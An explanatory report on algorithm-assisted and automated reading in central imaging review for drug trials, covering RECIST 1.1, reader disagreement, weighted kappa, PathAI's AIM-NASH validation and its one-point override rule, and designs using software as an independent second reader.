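# Algorithm-assisted and fully automated reading in central imaging review

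## How central imaging review works and where software enters it

In central imaging review, specialists called central readers read the images from a drug trial. They work away from the trial's hospitals and do not know which treatment a patient received. The images may be CT or MRI scans, endoscopy videos or digitised tissue slides. In many trials these readings supply the main result, such as whether tumours shrank, how long patients went before their cancer grew, or whether an inflamed bowel or a scarred liver healed. Much of the literature calls the process blinded independent central review.

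In ordinary central imaging review, people read the images and use software to view them and make calculations. Newer programs produce the measurement itself. A program can propose a value for a central reader to confirm, as AIM-NASH does with liver biopsies. It can also read independently alongside a human reader, or supply the trial's value with no human reading.

### Why trials read centrally

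Hospitals differ in how they take, display and interpret images. These differences rarely spoil a diagnosis in routine care, but in a trial they add noise to the endpoint, the measure used to judge the treatment, and can hide a real effect. *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives this as one reason to read images centrally. Another reason is bias. In an open-label trial, the local doctor knows who received the new drug and may see in a scan what they expect to see. A central facility can keep its readers from knowing which treatment each patient received, train them all in the same way and monitor their performance during the trial.

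FDA does not regard central reading as always necessary. Hospitals can report obvious findings, such as a fractured long bone or a bleed inside the skull. Gurudu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Tumor metrics imaging core labs*, cite several meta-analyses of randomised trials in which local radiologists did as well as central review, or better, at determining progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. They still favour central laboratories, mainly because busy hospital radiologists lack the time and special training that trial reading needs. They think blinded review matters most in trials that have no control group or do not conceal the treatment.

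Before reading starts, the sponsor (usually the drug's manufacturer) writes an imaging charter. It specifies how sites acquire the images, who may exclude unreadable ones, how many readers there are and what qualifies them, the order in which they see the scans, what clinical information they receive, when a reading becomes final and how the trial settles disagreements. FDA does not prescribe a format but asks that the charter be as rigorous as the trial protocol. It says the charter should describe the extent of any computer assistance, along with quality checks on critical functions and an audit trail (a time-stamped record of entries and changes) detailed enough to distinguish the reader's work from the software's. FDA also suggests that blinded outside readers verify a subset of the computer-generated analyses to look for systematic errors.

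### One scan from the hospital to the database

When a patient with lung cancer has a CT scan eight weeks into treatment, a technician at the hospital acquires it with the slice thickness and contrast timing specified in the charter or its manuals. Site staff replace the patient's name and other identifying details with a trial number and upload the files. The central facility logs their arrival and checks that the series is complete, that the trial number matches the patient, that the hospital used the same scanner and settings as last time, and that nothing obscures the anatomy. *Radiographic read paradigms and the roles of the central imaging laboratory* (Ellingson, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a review written for brain-tumour trials, recommends sorting scans into "optimal", "suboptimal, but usable" and "not-usable". A scan with missing slices would fall into the last group, and the facility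 would contact the hospital, perhaps to ask for a repeat.

A usable scan joins a reading queue. In the most common arrangement, locked time-sequential reading, the central reader opens the baseline scan, records the measurements and locks them, so nobody can change them later without a documented reason. The next visit's scan appears only after this. The reader is not told how many visits will follow, because the number of scans can indicate how long the patient went before the local doctor saw the disease progress.

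A second reader reads the same series without seeing the first reader's results. The charter defines which differences between the two readings count as a disagreement. In trials of progression-free survival, this is typically a difference in the date of progression. A third reader adjudicates disagreements. Under forced adjudication, the third reader must choose one of the two readings, while under open adjudication the third reader makes a new reading that may differ from both. The final values go onto an electronic case report form and then to the sponsor's statisticians. The facility archives the images and every original reading so that an inspector can later compare what each reader recorded.

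Some charters let readers revise their scores after a second look at the scans. In what FDA calls a hybrid presentation, the reader scores a patient's scans in random order, locks the scores, then sees the scans again in chronological order and may revise the scores, while the system tracks each change. Ellingson and colleagues recommend hybrid reading for late-phase brain-tumour trials, where lesions have ragged edges and adjudication rates exceed 40%. Hybrid reading long predates proposals to show readers a program's score, and it is a useful precedent for them because it lets new information change a reading without erasing the original.

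### How RECIST 1.1 turns diameters into categories

Most trials in solid tumours score scans by RECIST 1.1, the 2009 revision of the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors. At baseline the reader chooses target lesions to measure at every visit. There can be at most five, with no more than two in any organ, and each must be at least 10 mm across, or 15 mm for a lymph node (Iannessi and Beaumont, 2023, *Breaking down the RECIST 1.1 double read variability in lung trials*). The reader adds up the diameters of the target lesions, records all other disease as non-target lesions, and follows those by eye.

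Write *S*₀ for the sum of diameters at baseline, *S*min for the smallest sum so far in the trial, and *S* for today's sum. The target lesions then give one of four results:

- Complete response: all target lesions have disappeared, and any lymph nodes have shrunk to normal size.
- Partial response: *S* is at least 30% below *S*₀.
- Progression: *S* is at least 20% above *S*min, and the increase is at least 5 mm.
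- Stable disease: anything else.

Response and progression are measured from different reference points. The original article blurred this distinction in its definition of stable disease, and *The guidelines*, a web page of EORTC, the European cancer research organisation that hosts the criteria, corrects the error. The 5 mm condition for progression was new in 2009. According to *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours*, the paper that introduced version 1.1, it guards against calling progression too readily when the sum is very small. Growth from 15 to 18 mm is a 20% increase, but a 3 mm difference could be measurement error. Regardless of the sum, a patient also counts as progressing if non-target disease has unequivocally grown or an unequivocal new lesion has appeared.

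A hypothetical patient has two target lesions in the lung and one in the liver. The two readers' measurements match to the millimetre until week 16.

| Diameter in mm | Baseline, both readers | Week 8, both readers | Week 16, reader A | Week 16, reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion 1 | 25 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| Lung lesion 2 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Liver lesion | 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Sum | 60 | 50 | 59 | 61 |
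| Change from smallest sum | – | – | +9 mm (18%) | +11 mm (22%) |
| Category | – | Stable | Stable | Progression |

Here, a difference of one millimetre on each of two lesions determines whether the patient is judged to have progressed. If the tumours keep growing, reader A will call progression at the next visit, and the two readings will give this patient different progression-free times. Real cases are similar. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability*, show a patient for whom both readers chose the same lymph node and lung nodule and recorded identical baseline sums. Their later sums differed by 10 mm and then by 7 mm, and only one reader declared progression.

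### How often two central readers disagree

Disagreement is common even among experienced radiologists with the same training. *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2021) examined six trials with 1,833 patients and 10,684 patient visits. The two central readers gave different response categories at 34.3% of visits. During follow-up, 59.2% of patients had at least one such visit, since each extra scan is another chance to disagree. The readers disagreed on the date of progression, which matters most for progression-free survival, for 32.9% of patients.

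That last figure was higher in a later analysis of five lung cancer trials, *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues, 2026). The readers disagreed about the date of progression, or whether there was any, in 675 of 1,718 patients (39.3%). The two results don't independently confirm each other, because Median Technologies, the imaging contractor whose platform hosted all the readings, employed authors on both papers, and the trials ran in the same years, so some patients may be in both. Still, a disagreement rate between a third and two fifths looks like a fair expectation for lung cancer.

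In the 2026 data, the two readers agreed on only 297 of the 719 patients who were finally counted as progressing, and an adjudicator decided the other 422. About half of all disputes were over timing, with one reader calling progression later than the other. In four fifths of these, the delay was a single visit, or roughly six to twelve weeks in these trials.

Three causes account for most disputes, but the two papers classify them differently. In the 2021 analysis, adjudicators attributed 32.7% of disputes to the measurement of lesions, 31.6% to the choice of lesions and 28.8% to the detection of new lesions. The 2026 analysis has no separate category for the choice of lesions. In that analysis, new lesions alone accounted for 41.4% of disputes, the sum of diameters for 33.3%, non-target lesions for 11.8% and a mixture of causes for the rest.

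*Choice of lesions.* When a patient has many metastases, readers can legitimately choose different sets of five target lesions. In 43.5% of the 1,720 patients whom Iannessi and Beaumont studied, the two readers chose at least one target in different organs. The readers' baseline sums differed by 27% to 41% on average, depending on the trial. It is less clear how much harm this does. *Discrepancies of assessments in a RECIST 1.1 phase II clinical trial* (Beaumont, Evans and colleagues, 2018) compared hospital readers with central ones and found at least one different target in about 85% of patients, yet these patients needed adjudication no more often than those with identical targets. One possible reason is that different lesions in the same patient often grow and shrink together.

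Tumours are hard to measure because they have blurred or spiky edges, and collapsed lung beside a tumour can look like part of it. In the 2026 data, a rise in the sum of diameters was the least reliable sign of progression when it was the only sign. Adjudicators upheld it 59% of the time, compared with 89% when several signs indicated progression.

*New lesions.* A new spot in the lung may be cancer or temporary inflammation, and a denser patch of bone may be a new metastasis or an old one healing. When a new lesion was the only reason for a dispute, adjudicators accepted 88.4% of those in lymph nodes but 40.6% of those in the lung. Iannessi and colleagues note that blinding makes these judgments harder because it withholds clinical history that might settle a doubtful finding.

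Better training would remove only some of these disputes. Adjudicators and medical monitors in the 2021 analysis classed 25.8% of disputes as reading errors and 74.2% as medically justifiable differences, though the comments behind these classifications varied in quality. Software that only measured lesions already chosen by a reader could address perhaps a third of the disputes. To address the rest, it would have to choose the lesions or judge whether a new spot is cancer.

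### Agreement and accuracy

A raw percentage of agreement flatters readers who would often coincide by luck. For ordered scales, such as the grades that pathologists give to liver biopsies, researchers usually report weighted kappa instead. It compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement that chance would produce if each reader handed out grades at random, in his or her usual proportions, and it penalises large differences more than small ones:

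weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers grade the same 100 biopsies 0, 1 or 2, and each gives grade 0 to 50 of them, grade 1 to 30 and grade 2 to 20. They match on 72, differ by one grade on 24 and by two grades on 4. By chance they would match on 38, differ by one grade on 42 and by two on 20. With the common quadratic weights, a one-grade difference counts as 1 and a two-grade difference as 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − (24 + 16) ÷ (42 + 80), or 0.67. If a two-grade difference counts as only 2, the same readings give 0.61, and if all differences count equally, 0.55. Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. When nearly all biopsies have the same grade, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if the readers seldom differ.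 Comparing kappas across studies is therefore risky unless both the weights and the patients are similar.

None of this arithmetic involves the patient's true state, so two readers who make the same mistake agree perfectly. Ellingson and colleagues rotated the scan of one patient with a slow-growing brain tumour. A tilt of 9 degrees to the left produced apparent progression, and a further tilt of 10 degrees backwards produced an apparent partial response, though the tumour was the same throughout. Any number of readers could have agreed on either result. A single reader can also be consistent and wrong. Iannessi and colleagues show liver lesions that a radiologist called stable after nine evaluations, although the growth is visible when the first and last scans are compared side by side.

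Trials seldom have anything better than other readings to check a reading against. Tissue samples or the patient's survival may eventually show whether it was right, but not on the day of the scan. In their 2026 analysis, Beaumont and colleagues treated the adjudicator's decision as the truth and acknowledged that the actual truth may remain unknown. Studies of software face the same problem when they use a panel's consensus as the reference standard, the reading against which they judge all others. A locked algorithm, software whose parameters no longer change, always gives the same result for the same image file. This consistency is an advantage over human readers, but it doesn't show that the result is correct.

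### Three questions that separate the designs

Nearly every central reading uses software. The platform in the lung cancer trials checked that readers had not chosen too many target lesions, and Ellingson and colleagues recommend that software compute the response category from the radiologist's measurements. Such readings still count as unassisted because a person makes each measurement. A reading is no longer unassisted when a program supplies a measurement or score of its own.

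If readers see the software's number before judging an image, they may shift their own assessment towards it, an effect called anchoring. Withholding the number until they have judged the image prevents this.

What may the reader change? The answer determines whether a person who notices an error by the software has the power to correct it.

Even a careful, blinded reading may not affect a trial's main result. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a cancer trial in which two blinded central reviewers assessed each patient's scans. Their findings served only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on the primary analysis of progression-free survival, so replacing both reviewers with software would not have changed the primary result.

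| Design | What the reader sees before judging | What the reader may change | Whose value the trial analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | The images, without any measurement by software | The reader's own measurements, until they lock | The human readers', after any adjudication |
| Confirm-or-correct reading | The images together with the software's measurement | The software's measurement: the reader accepts, edits or rejects it | The value the reader signs, which may be the software's unaltered |
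| Independent second reader (software) | The images only; neither reader's result is visible until both are on record | The reader's own measurements, until they lock, but never the software's | The value that comes out of both readings under the charter's rule for agreement and disagreement |
| Fully automated reading | No reader judges the measurement; staff see image quality and flagged failures | Staff may exclude an image or act on a flagged failure, but do not edit the measurement | The software's |

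In confirm-or-correct reading, an override is a reader's recorded change to the software's value or rejection of it. In the independent design, disagreements may go to an adjudicator, as in ordinary double reading, or to a vote among three readers. Fully automated reading is the furthest from established practice. In 2021, Ellingson and colleagues noted extensive research on artificial-intelligence readings of brain tumours but did not recommend them without human interpretation or quality checks.

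In one arrangement that fits none of the rows neatly, a reader scores the images first, then sees the software's value and may revise the score. FDA mentions something close to this, a reader who uses a computer-assisted tool to complement an initial assessment, and leaves the details to the charter. Suppose reader A from the example above records 59 mm, the software then shows 61 mm, and reader A changes the sum to 61 mm. The initial reading was independent, since neither value could have influenced the other. But if the trial's analysis uses the 61 mm, it relies on a judgement the reader made after seeing the software's value, and that revision moved the patient from stable disease to progression. The design then belongs with assisted reading, next to confirm-or-correct. If the charter instead requires the locked 59 mm for analysis and limits the software to flagging possible mistakes for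 quality control, the trial's result comes from an unassisted reading.

Unlike confirm-or-correct reading, score-first reading lets an auditor see the reader's score for every patient before the software's number appeared and how far the reader changed it afterwards, provided the system keeps both the locked 59 and the revised 61.

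## The case for software that proposes and a reader who confirms

Supporters of confirm-or-correct reading point out that programs and specialists make different kinds of mistake. A locked algorithm applies the same standard to every image from the first visit to the last, while a specialist's standard drifts over time and two specialists rarely share one. But a program may score a badly faded slide, or a liver with some other disease, that a specialist would decline to score. The software therefore keeps the scoring consistent, and the reader checks that each image is good enough to score, looks for disease the software was not trained to recognise, catches gross errors and takes responsibility for the result.

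The design can also save specialists' time. In trials of fatty liver disease, several experts often score each biopsy independently. FDA (2025) called this process time-consuming and complicated by variable scoring. One reader working with software could do the scoring instead.

The best-documented example is PathAI's AIM-NASH. It scores liver biopsies in trials of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Two regulators have qualified the tool, meaning they accept it for a stated purpose in drug development. The human medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its opinion in February 2025, and FDA announced its decision that December.

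### What the reader may change

The meaning of "confirming" a software measurement depends on what the charter lets the reader do about a disagreement. For the lung cancer patient in the earlier RECIST example, the software might measure 61 mm (progression) where the reader would have measured 59 mm (stable disease).

With free editing, the reader enters 59 mm and the trial analyses that value.

Under an accept-or-reject rule, a reader who would change the software's 61 mm to 59 mm cannot do so. The reader must either sign 61 mm or reject it, and a rejected scan is read another way, perhaps by two readers who measure it without the software. The reader has to decide whether a 2 mm difference justifies that.

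A charter can also allow the reader to edit the software's measurement only when the two differ by more than a set threshold. If the threshold were 5 mm, the reader would have to accept the software's 61 mm, and the patient would count as progressing. A reader who measured 54 mm could override the software because the difference would be 7 mm.

Tighter rules keep more of the readers' inconsistency out of the endpoint, but they also stop readers from correcting small errors. AIM-NASH combines an accept-or-reject decision with a threshold.

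### How AIM-NASH scores a biopsy

Pathologists grade MASH on four scales. Steatosis (the amount of fat) and lobular inflammation each run from 0 to 3. Ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, runs from 0 to 2. These three add up to an activity score of 0 to 8. Fibrosis, or scarring, has its own scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis.

AIM-NASH first uses neural networks to label each pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, scar or something else. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Further networks then turn the resulting map into the four scores. They learned from scores by ten pathologists, some of whom graded more severely than others. The model estimated each pathologist's bias during training and leaves those biases out when it scores a new biopsy. This correction is the technical basis for the claim that the software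 supplies a common standard.

The reader sees the slide and the scores, and can switch on coloured overlays that mark where the software found each feature. The overlays are meant to help the reader check the scores, but the evidence for them is mixed. In a separate test, they met PathAI's accuracy target for every feature except ballooning, where one of three pathologists identified a group of ballooned cells that neither the other two nor the software had marked. Readers in the main validation study rated the overlays useful or very useful in about 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the feature, and were neutral in 40% to 50%.

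### The one-point rule

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows the tool to aid "a single central pathologist" in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both in choosing patients and in judging outcomes that depend on biopsy. Laboratories must scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner. The pathologist first confirms that the sample is fit to score and looks for any additional findings, then accepts or rejects each of the four scores. The qualification does not cover cirrhosis as a final trial endpoint.

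A pathologist can accept the software's score without agreeing with it exactly. If the pathologist's own view is within one point of the score, they record agreement and sign the case. If it differs by two points, they reject the score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), written to answer EMA's questions, adds that if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's scores are final. Individual trial protocols may define the steps after a rejection differently. A second set of answers with the same title, from January 2024, states that readers "may change a score if they disagree by more than 1". They may also reject a slide at any time because of its quality or because they see another disease.

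On scales this short, a one-point tolerance covers a lot of ground. The table follows directly from the rule.

| Software's score | Ballooning (0–2): reader's grades that allow rejection | Steatosis or inflammation (0–3): reader's grades that allow rejection | Fibrosis (0–4): reader's stages that allow rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 | None | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
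| 3 | – | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0, 1 or 2 |

When the software grades ballooning as 1, a reader cannot reject the grade as wrong, because every other grade is within one point of it. In an earlier validation study, an expert panel gave grade 1 to 49% of 597 biopsies.

One point can also decide whether a patient has responded to treatment. A common endpoint, resolution of steatohepatitis, requires a ballooning grade of 0 and an inflammation grade of 0 or 1. If the software grades ballooning as 1 in a follow-up biopsy and the reader sees none, the trial records that the disease has not resolved. Another common endpoint is a one-stage improvement in fibrosis. For both endpoints, an error too small for the reader to correct can change the patient's result.

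### The clinical validation

PathAI tested the whole workflow, including the reader, on 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed trials. Of these, 694 came from REGENERATE, a phase 3 trial of obeticholic acid; 523 from a phase 2 trial of semaglutide; and 284 from FALCON 2, a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin in patients with cirrhosis. The samples included biopsies from patients who had failed screening and from patients already on treatment.

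Two liver pathologists scored each case to provide the reference standard, and a third broke ties. Eight pathologists scored the biopsies manually, with at least three manual readings per case. Six pathologists scored them with AIM-NASH, and each case received one final assisted score. PathAI compared both sets of scores with the panel's using linearly weighted kappa, which counts a two-grade difference twice as much as a one-grade difference. Assisted reading would pass if its kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of manual reading, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. In a further analysis, PathAI compared the software's own scores with the panel's.

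| Weighted kappa with the expert panel | Manual reading | Assisted reading | Software alone | Assisted minus software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.002 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.001 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.017 |

Assisted reading passed on all four features. It was significantly better than manual reading for inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists find hardest to grade consistently. It made almost no difference for steatosis and fibrosis, and the EMA acknowledged that there was no net gain.

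The advantage in ballooning looks more secure than the one in inflammation. The earlier validation study, which tested the software without a reader on about 600 other samples, also found a large advantage in ballooning, with a kappa of 0.597 for the software against 0.430 for manual readers. For inflammation it found almost none, 0.412 against 0.402. The software's kappa for inflammation hardly changed between the two studies, while the manual readers' fell to 0.297. PathAI attributed the difference to the larger and more varied set of biopsies in the clinical validation. That may be right, but it means the size of the benefit depends heavily on how well the unassisted readers do.

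EMA also questioned the comparator. In a trial, AIM-NASH with one reader would replace a panel, so beating the average individual pathologist is not quite the relevant test. In response, PathAI combined three manual readings of each case into a consensus score and compared it with the expert panel's consensus score. The manual consensus agreed more closely with the expert panel than assisted reading did on steatosis (0.743 against 0.676), fibrosis (0.719 against 0.655) and inflammation (0.443 against 0.422). Assisted reading agreed more closely on ballooning (0.563 against 0.522). All the differences fell within the permitted margin of 0.1. A sponsor that switched from three readers to one assisted reader might therefore lose some agreement with experts on fibrosis, often a main endpoint, while needing fewer pathologists and getting more repeatable scores.

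Older studies by a network of specialist liver pathologists reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.84 for fibrosis, well above any in the table. Some of that gap may come from how the kappas were calculated. PathAI first told EMA that those studies had used linear weights, as its own did. In January 2024 PathAI corrected this, explaining that the older studies had used a different method, which tends to produce higher values. The opinion EMA published in 2025 still contains the mistaken account.

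FDA summarised the evidence more cautiously than EMA. It described assisted readers' agreement with the expert consensus as "similar" to that of individual pathologists and did not claim it was superior. According to its announcement, pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation and review both the whole slide image and the software's output before accepting or rejecting the scores. FDA did not mention the one-point tolerance, the second pathologist or the choice of scanner there, but a short public announcement would probably leave out such details, so the omission is weak evidence that the American terms differ. According to PathAI (2025), FDA qualified the tool through its programme for biomarkers, under the tool's new name, AIM-MASH AI Assist.

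### How much the reader adds to the score

The last column of the table weakens the case for this design. If the reader corrects the software's mistakes, assisted scores should agree with the expert panel more closely than the software's own scores do, but the difference is 0.003 or less for three of the four features.

EMA noticed something similar when it compared the two validation studies. It accepted that a pathologist's involvement had "face value", but told PathAI that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data".

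Fibrosis is the only score that readers may have improved. In PathAI's cross-table of assisted and panel stages, assisted scores differed from the panel's by a total of 529 stages across 1,429 biopsies. A gain of 0.017 in kappa corresponds to about 26 fewer stages of disagreement, or roughly a twentieth of the total. This may overstate the readers' effect because the uncertainty ranges of the two kappas overlap. The assisted figure also covers 23 fewer biopsies, so some of the gain could come from leaving out slides that are hard to score.

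However, EMA reports "1-stage disagreement" with AIM-NASH in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-stage disagreement in 0.27% (steatosis) to 1.83% (fibrosis), so we cannot conclude that the readers agreed with nearly everything. The opinion does not define these percentages, which could describe three different things.

The disagreement rates probably don't count differences between the software and the expert panel. In the fibrosis results, the final assisted stages were one stage away from the panel's in 465 of 1,429 biopsies (33%), and the software's own kappa was slightly lower than that of the assisted readings. These results don't fit a one-stage disagreement rate of at most 22%.

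They might count changes readers made to the software's scores. But the one-point rule forbids one-stage changes, and if readers had made that many, their final scores would have differed from one another far more than they did.

The remaining explanation is that the percentages count cases in which the assisted reader would have given a different score. If so, readers disagreed with the software by one point on about one score in five or six, but the software's score was kept. The tiny differences in the table would then show how little readers could change under this rule. They would not show whether free editing would have brought the scores closer to the panel's or moved them further away.

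### Why assisted readers agree almost perfectly

In the validation, pathologists agreed with each other much more closely when they used AIM-NASH. When two pathologists scored the same slide with the software, their weighted kappa for steatosis was between 0.958 and 1, compared with 0.503 to 0.734 for pairs without it. The kappas were 0.973 to 1 with the software and 0.281 to 0.448 without it for ballooning, and 0.906 to 1 and 0.091 to 0.735 for fibrosis. For lobular inflammation, every assisted pair agreed perfectly, while unassisted pairs had kappas of −0.047 to 0.466. These comparisons used only 79 slides, or 74 for fibrosis.

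Much of this agreement follows from the rule. Suppose the software puts a biopsy at fibrosis stage 2, while one pathologist thinks it is stage 1 and another thinks it is stage 3. Reading alone, they would differ by two stages. With AIM-NASH, both are within one point of the software's score, so both sign stage 2 and the study records perfect agreement.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two readers would each change one score in five by one grade if allowed, and that they choose those slides independently. With free editing, both would keep the software's score on 64% of slides, only one would change it on 32%, and both would change it on 4%. Their scores would therefore match on 64% to 68% of slides. Under the one-point rule, their scores would match on every slide. The true effect of the rule could be smaller, because readers who objected to the same slides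 in the same direction would agree perfectly even with free editing. The validation did not measure this effect.

Unassisted pathologists in the earlier study agreed with one another on an average of 45% of slides for inflammation, 56% for ballooning, 62% for fibrosis and 70% for steatosis. So pathologists apparently disagreed with the software less often than with one another. This may be because the software's scores sit near the middle of expert opinion, as its training was meant to ensure, or because the assisted readers anchored on those scores. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because these readers did not record their own scores before seeing the software's.

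Near-perfect agreement is still useful to a trial. If the software supplies nearly all the scores, it matters less which pathologist reads the biopsy, and a baseline biopsy and a follow-up a year later are scored the same way. But the agreement comes from the locked algorithm and the rule that protects its scores, so it is not evidence that the readers checked those scores independently and came to the same view.

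### What kappa leaves out

PathAI answered EMA's challenge by arguing that the reader's value lies mainly in work other than scoring. It agreed that the software alone performed "just as well or better than a pathologist alone" on the validation slides. But a future trial might involve a drug with a new mechanism, a different staining method or a different biopsy schedule, and PathAI wanted a pathologist there as a control. The pathologist also checks that the sample contains enough tissue, confirms the diagnosis and looks for other findings, none of which the algorithm was trained to do. PathAI gave no data on how often a reader's intervention had prevented a mistake.

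Kappa counts only slides that have a score from both sides, so it does not reflect how many the assisted readers left unscored. For steatosis, the expert panel scored 1,481 biopsies, the software scored 1,480, and the assisted readers scored 1,467. For fibrosis, the numbers were 1,453, 1,452 and 1,429. The assisted readers therefore scored 14 fewer biopsies than the panel for steatosis and 24 fewer for fibrosis. Some of the unscored slides may have been too poor to trust. In other cases the readers may have been overcautious, which would mean that a real trial would lose some data. When PathAI reran its analysis with each missing assisted score set as far as possible from the panel's, assisted reading still passed.

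The panel could not score 20 biopsies for steatosis and 48 for fibrosis, so these were left out of every comparison. A reader's judgement about slide quality might matter most for these biopsies. PathAI told EMA that AIM-NASH always returns a score if tissue is present, although it failed on seven blurred slides in the clinical validation. In a trial with no reader, the software could have entered a score for many of the biopsies that the panel could not score.

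The argument that a reader can catch unusual disease is reasonable, but these studies barely tested it, because all the clinical validation slides came from completed MASH trials, where pathologists had already examined them. EMA still relied on the reader for this task, although the validation did not measure how well readers perform it. PathAI had listed conditions not covered during the software's development, including unfamiliar artefacts, tissue from other organs, unusual stains, very small samples and biopsies broken into many pieces. EMA considered these gaps relatively unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. It applied the same reasoning when scores varied somewhat between scanning sites, since a pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan.

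A little evidence suggests that readers do not always notice gross errors, even when they have the power to correct them. After review by the assisted readers, 32 of the 1,429 fibrosis stages, or 2.2%, were still two stages away from the panel's. In 15 of these, the panel assigned stage 1 and the assisted readers assigned stage 3. The rule would have let a reader reject scores like these. The panel may have been wrong in some cases, and the readers may have caught other large errors that do not appear in the final scores.

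### The defence of the one-point rule

PathAI regards limits on changing the software's score as a necessary part of the method, though a critic might object that they can make a qualified specialist sign a score that he or she would not have given. PathAI argues that a one-point disagreement usually reflects the specialist's habits. Some pathologists count as ballooned many cells that others would pass over. If readers could adjust every score to their own taste, they would bring back the inconsistency that the software was meant to remove.

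The rule also guards against enrolment bias. A patient may need a ballooning grade of at least 1 or a fibrosis stage below 4 to enter a trial. Pathologists tend to resolve borderline cases in favour of inclusion, which can fill a trial with patients who are less ill or more ill than the protocol intended. The one-point rule prevents a reader from moving a patient across these thresholds with a small adjustment.

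The validation results support this defence more strongly for some features than for others. For ballooning, and less securely for inflammation, the software agreed with the expert panel better than the average manual reader did, so letting such readers edit scores freely could easily make the scores worse. However, a reader who objects to a particular score may have noticed something real. PathAI could test this by checking whether the panel agreed with the reader or the software in disputed cases, but EMA's opinion reports no such comparison. For fibrosis, manual readers did about as well as the software, with kappas of 0.645 and 0.636, so there is no general reason to prefer the software's stage to the pathologist's when they differ by one.

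At fibrosis stage 1, there is some reason to prefer the pathologist's reading. Results by stage, which EMA requested from PathAI, show that manual readers agreed with the panel on 60.0% of the biopsies it put at stage 1, while assisted readers agreed on 34.7%. EMA thought it debatable whether this was chance or a systematic feature of the tool. Chance seems unlikely, since PathAI's uncertainty range for the difference runs from 18 to 34 percentage points. At stage 3, assisted readers matched the panel more often than manual readers did (79.4% versus 66.7%), but they also assigned stage 3 more often when the panel had not.

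PathAI replied that the study was too small for firm conclusions about single stages, that the panel is itself an imperfect standard and that accuracy should be judged together with reproducibility. It also pointed out that the panel and assisted reading placed almost the same number of biopsies at stages 2 and 3, the usual range for entry into these trials (943 and 944, respectively). But these were not all the same biopsies. Of the 170 that the panel placed at stage 1, assisted reading placed 62 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3, so 77 would have met the fibrosis requirement for trial entry only under assisted reading.

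For the 62 biopsies, the score differed from the panel's by one stage. A pathologist who correctly read one of those slides as stage 1 would have had to sign stage 2, unless the slide itself gave grounds for rejection. EMA advises sponsors to analyse separately how rejected slides affect the estimated benefit of a drug, but that analysis would leave out these biopsies, because under the rule the pathologist had accepted the score.

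## The case for software as an independent second reader

Pathologists in the AIM-NASH validation saw the software's scores first, so the study could not show how much of their agreement was due to anchoring. Supporters of an independent second reader would avoid this problem by keeping the two readings separate. Trials pay for two central readers because each can expose the other's mistakes, which works only if neither has influenced the other. On this view, software should replace one of the two human readers, the trial should hide each result until both are recorded, and a human should settle disagreements.

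Using software as an independent second reader saves less specialist time than confirm-or-correct reading, because one specialist still measures every image unaided and another reads the disputed ones. In exchange, every image has a human reading that the software cannot have influenced.

### From two locked readings to one result

The lung cancer patient in the earlier example had a smallest sum of diameters of 50 mm. At week 16, the imaging platform runs the software on the scan and stores its result, 61 mm, where reader A cannot see it. Reader A measures 59 mm and locks the reading, and the platform then compares the two measurements.

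Earlier results also have to stay hidden from the human reader. If reader A learns at week 8 that the software measured larger tumours and that an adjudicator agreed with the software, reader A may record larger measurements at week 16. A charter can prevent this by postponing adjudication until both readings of the patient's whole series are complete. Decisions about who may enter the trial cannot wait that long, so the charter might assign those to a different reader.

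The charter must also define a disagreement. If a disagreement is a difference in response category, the week 16 scan goes to adjudication, because Reader A's 59 mm means stable disease and the software's 61 mm means progression. If it is a difference of more than 5 mm between the sums, the two readings agree, and the charter needs a rule for choosing the value to analyse. Their average, 60 mm, is exactly 20% above the smallest sum and so also counts as progression. A wide tolerance sends fewer scans to adjudication, but a formula then determines the result in some of the closest cases.

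For scans that go to adjudication, the charter should specify whether the adjudicator sees both values and whether they know which came from the software.

### Two-plus-one voting

Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, worked out a detailed scheme for settling disagreements between readers who grade inflammation on colonoscopy videos from 0 to 3 in ulcerative colitis trials. Both worked at Quintiles, which runs trials for drug manufacturers. All the readers in their scheme are human, and software only manages the queue.

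The endoscopist who performed the examination gives one score, and a blinded off-site reader gives another. If the scores match, the result is final. If they differ, another off-site reader scores the examination, and the score that two readers agree on becomes final. If all three scores differ, the trial can use the median while someone investigates. Gottlieb and Hussain expected such exceptions in fewer than 5% of cases. They borrowed the idea for this voting scheme from a NASA operating system for spacecraft, in which a third computer can stay idle unless the first two disagree.

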